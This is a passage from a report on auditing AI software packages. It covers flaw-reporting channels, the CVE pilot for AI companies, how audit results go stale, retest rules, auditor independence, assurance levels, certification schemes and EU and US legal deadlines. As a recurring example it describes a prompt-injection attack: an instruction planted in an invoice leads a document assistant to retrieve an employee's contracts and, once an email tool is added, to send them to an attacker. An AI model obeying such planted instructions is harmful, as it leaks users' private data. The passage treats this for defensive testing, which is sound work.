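*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a working version of the reporting system. It has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that without it, filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

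FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to CERT/CC, a long-established centre for coordinating software disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review each report and, if disclosure seems warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. An auditor who finds a flaw shared by several products could reasonably report it to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI now and also contact the known suppliers directly.

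### The 2026 pilot for AI companies

In 2026 the CVE Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to issue CVE identifiers for flaws that their models find in other people's software. This authority is separate from the dispute over flaws in AI models.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms on which AI companies may assign CVE identifiers. The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review. A person must validate each finding, and the company must provide reproducible evidence. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company must let the supplier assign the identifier.

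The invented supplier isn't a CNA. If Anthropic's model found a flaw in the supplier's document parser, Anthropic would have to contact the supplier and let it choose any CNA. If no CNA had issued a number after 72 hours, Anthropic could issue one and publish the record. That is very little time for a small company to write and ship a repair. Under the terms, participants should avoid exposing unpatched flaws where they can, but there is no minimum repair period.

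### The growth in reported vulnerabilities

The pilot began during a steep rise in CVE records. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) gives these monthly counts:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4,010 | 6,236 | 56% |
| April | 4,033 | 5,814 | 44% |
| May | 3,980 | 6,937 | 74% |
| June | 3,682 | 7,952 | 116% |
| July | 3,774 | 9,761 | 159% |
| August | 3,629 | 10,536 | 190% |

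There were 47,236 records in these six months of 2026, compared with the 48,171 that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports for all of 2025. The rise surprised even specialists, and the August figure was almost double the 5,499 that Gamblin (2026) had predicted in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*.

AI probably explains much of the increase, but not all of it. Records were already up 27.9% in mid-April, only days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Gamblin's forecast also depended on GitHub continuing to add records for older flaws and on VulnCheck's output, which reached 10,299 records in a recent 180-day period.

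AI finds more flaws than there are CVE records. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's models for security work, has helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. Many may never get a CVE identifier, because people have to check them first and some may be duplicates or in unreleased software.

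At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports. Many said that false reports now look professional, so spotting them takes longer. In August, a CISA official told a conference that the program "will find a way to scale", while CVE board member Katie Noble doubted that it could keep up.

Suppliers and CNAs therefore respond to auditors more slowly. Speakers at the forum asked for short reports with a working demonstration, a test and, where possible, a proposed patch. The auditor in the invented example already has most of this for the path traversal flaw, and should send the file name that triggers the flaw and a description of the missing check rather than the whole audit report.

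## How long a report stays valid and who may rely on it

An audit report describes one version of a package at the time the auditor tested it. A buyer usually wants to know about the version running today, and so has to judge what has changed since the tests. The buyer also has to judge how far to trust an auditor whom the supplier chose and hired.

### Why results age

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper covers the largest AI developers, which change their systems constantly, so a report on a package that runs on a customer's own server may stay valid longer.

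An audit report on an AI package goes out of date for some of the same reasons as one on ordinary software. If someone publishes a flaw in one of the invented document assistant's 85 libraries the day after the audit, the dependency check is out of date even though the package hasn't changed. A scanner can repeat that check every night with almost no effort. Behavioural results also go out of date without any change to the package, because an attack that nobody knew in March may work in June. At 50 new files a day, the document store gains about 4,500 files in three months that the auditor never saw.

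Hosted models are harder to track because the provider can change them without the customer installing anything. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%.

A customer can watch for changes of this kind. Suppose the invented assistant used a hosted model, and the customer ran the planted invoice 20 times every night, with an alarm if the judge flagged four or more summaries. At the audited rate of 6%, the alarm would go off by chance about once every five weeks. If the rate rose to 30%, the alarm would have an 89% chance of going off on the first night. If it rose only to 12%, the chance would be 21% each night, and the customer would wait about five nights on average. However, the test covers one known attack, and a model update could weaken the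 assistant against other attacks without changing the test's result.

### Changes that call for a retest

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and should lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. It admits that there is no consensus yet on how big a change should count. For the invented assistant, a reasonable set of rules would be:

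| Change | What to test again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, including a compressed copy | All behavioural tests, plus the scan and signature check of the new file | Tests of unchanged code, such as the upload service |
| System prompt | All behavioural tests | Tests of code, libraries and model files |
| Temperature, or the number of retrieved passages | Attacks and ordinary use at the new settings | Tests of code, libraries and model files |
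| A new tool, or wider permissions for an old one | The list of attackers, the tool's permissions and every planted-instruction attack | Tests of the login, document parser and model file |
| A new source of documents | Attacks planted in that source, and access rules in the search index | Tests that don't involve retrieved documents |
| A library update | The dependency scan and the code that uses the library | Behavioural tests, unless the library runs the model or prepares its input |
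| A newly published attack | That attack | Other results, with their original dates |
| No known change for 12 months | Everything | Nothing |

The row for a new tool requires a lot of work because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the supplier gives the assistant a tool for sending email. In the audited version, an instruction in an invoice to look up the employee's contracts could only make the assistant show the text on that employee's screen. With the email tool, the assistant could send the text to the attacker, even though the search and the email tool might each pass their own tests.

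The source of new data matters more than the number of files. The 50 daily files come from sources the auditor has already considered, so they shouldn't trigger any new review, but letting the assistant read customers' emails should, because it lets a new group of strangers send text to the model.

A small test can miss a large increase in risk, though suppliers will be tempted to rely on one after a small change. If a supplier rewrites one line of the system prompt and the attack then succeeds in 3 of 50 trials, the rate is 6%, the same as before. But the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 16%, so the test can't rule out that the new prompt has more than doubled the risk.

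### Carrying results forward

The auditor doesn't have to repeat every test for each release, provided the record shows which components each result depended on. For example, the path traversal test depends on the upload service and its settings. If their hashes are the same in versions 2.4.1 and 2.5.0, the auditor can copy the result into the new report. Each release still needs its own signed attestation, because its component list has a new hash.

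A copied result should keep its original date and version. Otherwise a supplier could copy the same result into a new report every year, so a four-year-old result would look recent and the 12-month limit would never apply. The supplier also shouldn't decide alone which changes require a retest, because every retest costs it money. The contract can set those rules in advance, and a program can compare hashes to detect changes.

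Different parts of an audit need different schedules. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a deep review once or twice a year for matters that change slowly, such as governance, a review after each release or serious incident, and continuous automatic monitoring of settings and the behaviour of hosted interfaces. For a small package, running the nightly dependency scan and testing a few known attacks is probably enough monitoring.

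### Who pays, and what the auditor could see

The supplier normally chooses and pays the auditor. A contract can ensure that the fee doesn't depend on the result, but *Frontier AI Auditing* considers this insufficient because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. It notes that other professions treat a client that provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. With so few large AI developers, an auditing firm might struggle to stay below such a limit. The limit should be easier to meet for package audits, since there are many more suppliers. Several buyers could also commission one audit together, but they would have to agree on its scope.

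*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, that firms keep auditing separate from consulting, and that people who move between an auditor and a developer observe a waiting period. These rules are hard to follow strictly when the field has few experts and many of them own shares in AI companies. As a compromise, it suggests letting a recent employee work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

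An independent auditor is of little use without the skills the audit requires. A firm that tests web servers well may never have designed an adaptive attack on a model, and if so, it should hire someone who has. The lead auditor remains responsible for the whole report, including any gaps between the specialists' work.

If a supplier withholds something without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* says the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. In the invented case, a refusal to show the ticket tool's code would count against the supplier, not just shorten the report. The supplier should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and the final record should include its objections and the auditor's answers.

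A buyer should also check whether the contract allows it to rely on the report. A SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a service company's controls, is meant for the audited company and informed readers such as its customers, not the general public. A buyer outside the intended group may have no claim against the auditor if the report is wrong.

### Stated levels of assurance

A short test and a long investigation can both end with "no serious problems found". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell them apart. The costs are its own loose estimates:

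| Level | Length | Access | Cost | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the system and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
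| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at that time and AAL-4 as infeasible. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

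The levels don't transfer well to packages. They rate an examination of a company, and even the cheapest costs more than a small supplier could pay. Each level also combines a length of audit with a kind of access, so no single level describes the audit of the invented assistant. The auditor read all the source code and ran the weights privately, which goes beyond the queries typical of AAL-1, but interviewed nobody and spent only a few weeks. A package report can borrow the idea by stating how long the work took, what the auditor could see, and which of the supplier's claims the auditor accepted without checking.

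### Self-assessment, testing and certification

The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR for AI, a public register based on its AI Controls Matrix. At Level 1, a supplier fills in a questionnaire about its controls, and no outsider audits the answers. The Alliance also offers a "Valid-AI-ted" badge at this level, for which software checks the questionnaire (*Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*). The software examines the answers and not the product, so a well-written false answer could presumably score well.

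Level 2 involves a third party. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a supplier needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a scored questionnaire when the alliance launched the level in November 2025. There are now four routes, based on ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or SOC 2. All four start from an examination of an organisation's controls, so they share the weakness of company certificates described earlier.

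AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC looks for gaps in the supplier's controls, helps close them, and then attacks the agent with prompt injections and other tests. An accredited firm then audits the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, one of those firms. The certificate lasts 12 months, and according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the supplier must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

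The quarterly tests are an advantage over a yearly audit. The scheme's independence is more doubtful. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps suppliers prepare for its own tests, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against mixing consulting and auditing in this way. Two contributors to that paper work for AIUC.

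AIUC's founders reply that certifying agents carelessly would cost them money, because they would have to pay claims on the agents they insure. This argument is reasonable for harms that the insurance covers, if AIUC keeps enough of the risk itself. It is weaker for uninsured agents and for people who are harmed but can't claim.

The supplier also decides what AIUC-1 covers, because the scheme doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the auditors examined, and to request the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate.

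| Route | What a pass tells a buyer about the planted invoice |
|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The supplier says it has controls against prompt injection |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An outsider has examined the company's controls |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC has attacked an agent that the supplier selected, perhaps with other tools or settings |
| Independent audit of the package | How often the attack worked on a stated version |

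The register can now show several of these at once. Since June 2026, listed companies that hold an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entry, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026). A buyer who sees that a supplier is "in the STAR Registry" still has to look up what the supplier did to be listed.

### Whether certification improves security

Older schemes give reason to doubt that customers can rely on a certificate's level alone. Windows 2000 earned a Common Criteria certificate at assurance level 4 in October 2002. The requirements assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 machines by exploiting a flaw in a network service. The evaluators may have followed the scheme exactly, but a customer who knew only the level could easily have expected protection against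 a worm.

In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a library in Infineon's security chips generated weak keys, so an attacker could calculate some secret keys from public ones. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards had the flaw. Laboratories had certified affected chips at level 5 or above, and missing this flaw is harder to excuse because cryptography was the chips' main purpose.

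Certificates can also discourage patching. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version, so a customer who installs a security patch may be running an uncertified product until the supplier has the change reviewed. AI packages change more often, which would make this problem worse.

The current dispute over SOC 2 is about whether auditors did the checks at all. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. According to Inc., Delve disputes this and attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard templates. The allegations are unproven, and even if they are true, fraud at one company would be weak evidence against careful auditors.

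There are signs of a wider problem, though. Sean Linton, who chairs a SOC 2 working group at the American accountants' institute, warns in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) that speed may reduce quality and objectivity. The institute planned to contact reviewers of SOC 2 firms' work early in each review, starting in June 2026.

Defenders answer that bad examinations don't discredit good ones. In *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), the accounting firm AAFCPAs accepts that a report alone doesn't guarantee that controls work, but argues that a proper examination traces each control to the system it came from and checks that it worked over a period of time. The firm has an interest in this answer, but the distinction is useful. An auditor who searches six months of the invented supplier's logs for unapproved tickets learns much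 more than one who only reads the supplier's rule that tickets need approval.

A flaw in a certified chip doesn't show that certification was useless, because uncertified chips might have had more flaws. Testing this would require comparing similar products or companies with and without certificates. The UK government has reported that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, made 92% fewer insurance claims. But careful organisations are more likely to join, so some of the difference would probably exist without the scheme.

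None of this evidence concerns AI packages. It supports the view that certificates can help when the scheme tests controls that stop common attacks, but that a buyer still needs to read what the auditor tested.

### Legal uses and their dates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. The threats it covers include data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. An audit report can be part of the evidence of compliance, but for most high-risk uses the provider may carry out the required conformity assessment itself.

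The EU has postponed these duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that part of the aim was to have standards and guidance ready before the rules apply.

| EU rule | Use for an audit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15, for stand-alone high-risk systems | Evidence of robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |
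| AI Act, Article 15, for high-risk systems built into products | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Recognising a flaw that attackers are already using | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Conformity assessment and the component list | 11 December 2027 |

The invented assistant isn't high-risk when it answers questions about invoices. It probably would be if a customer used it to rank job applicants, and an audit of its ordinary use wouldn't cover that purpose.

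The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to affect the package's supplier, because it covers most software sold in the EU, with or without AI. Most suppliers may assess their own products, but some products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. The supplier must draw up a machine-readable component list, but it need only cover top-level dependencies, and the supplier doesn't have to publish it. A list that satisfies the Act could therefore omit the datasets and model lineage that an AI auditor needs.

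Under both laws, a "substantial modification" after sale can require a new conformity assessment. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system keeps learning can describe expected changes in the first assessment, and those changes then don't count as substantial. Neither law makes clear whether a given set of new weights is a substantial modification, so suppliers will still need rules like those in the table of changes.

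European standards should eventually make the legal requirements more concrete. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has formally recognised for a law, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, to support Article 15 of the AI Act. Auditors can already use ETSI's EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, but following it doesn't by itself create a presumption that a product meets the Act's requirements.

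In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a voluntary promise about how companies supervise their own models, which doesn't call for an audit of any particular package. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety". They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.
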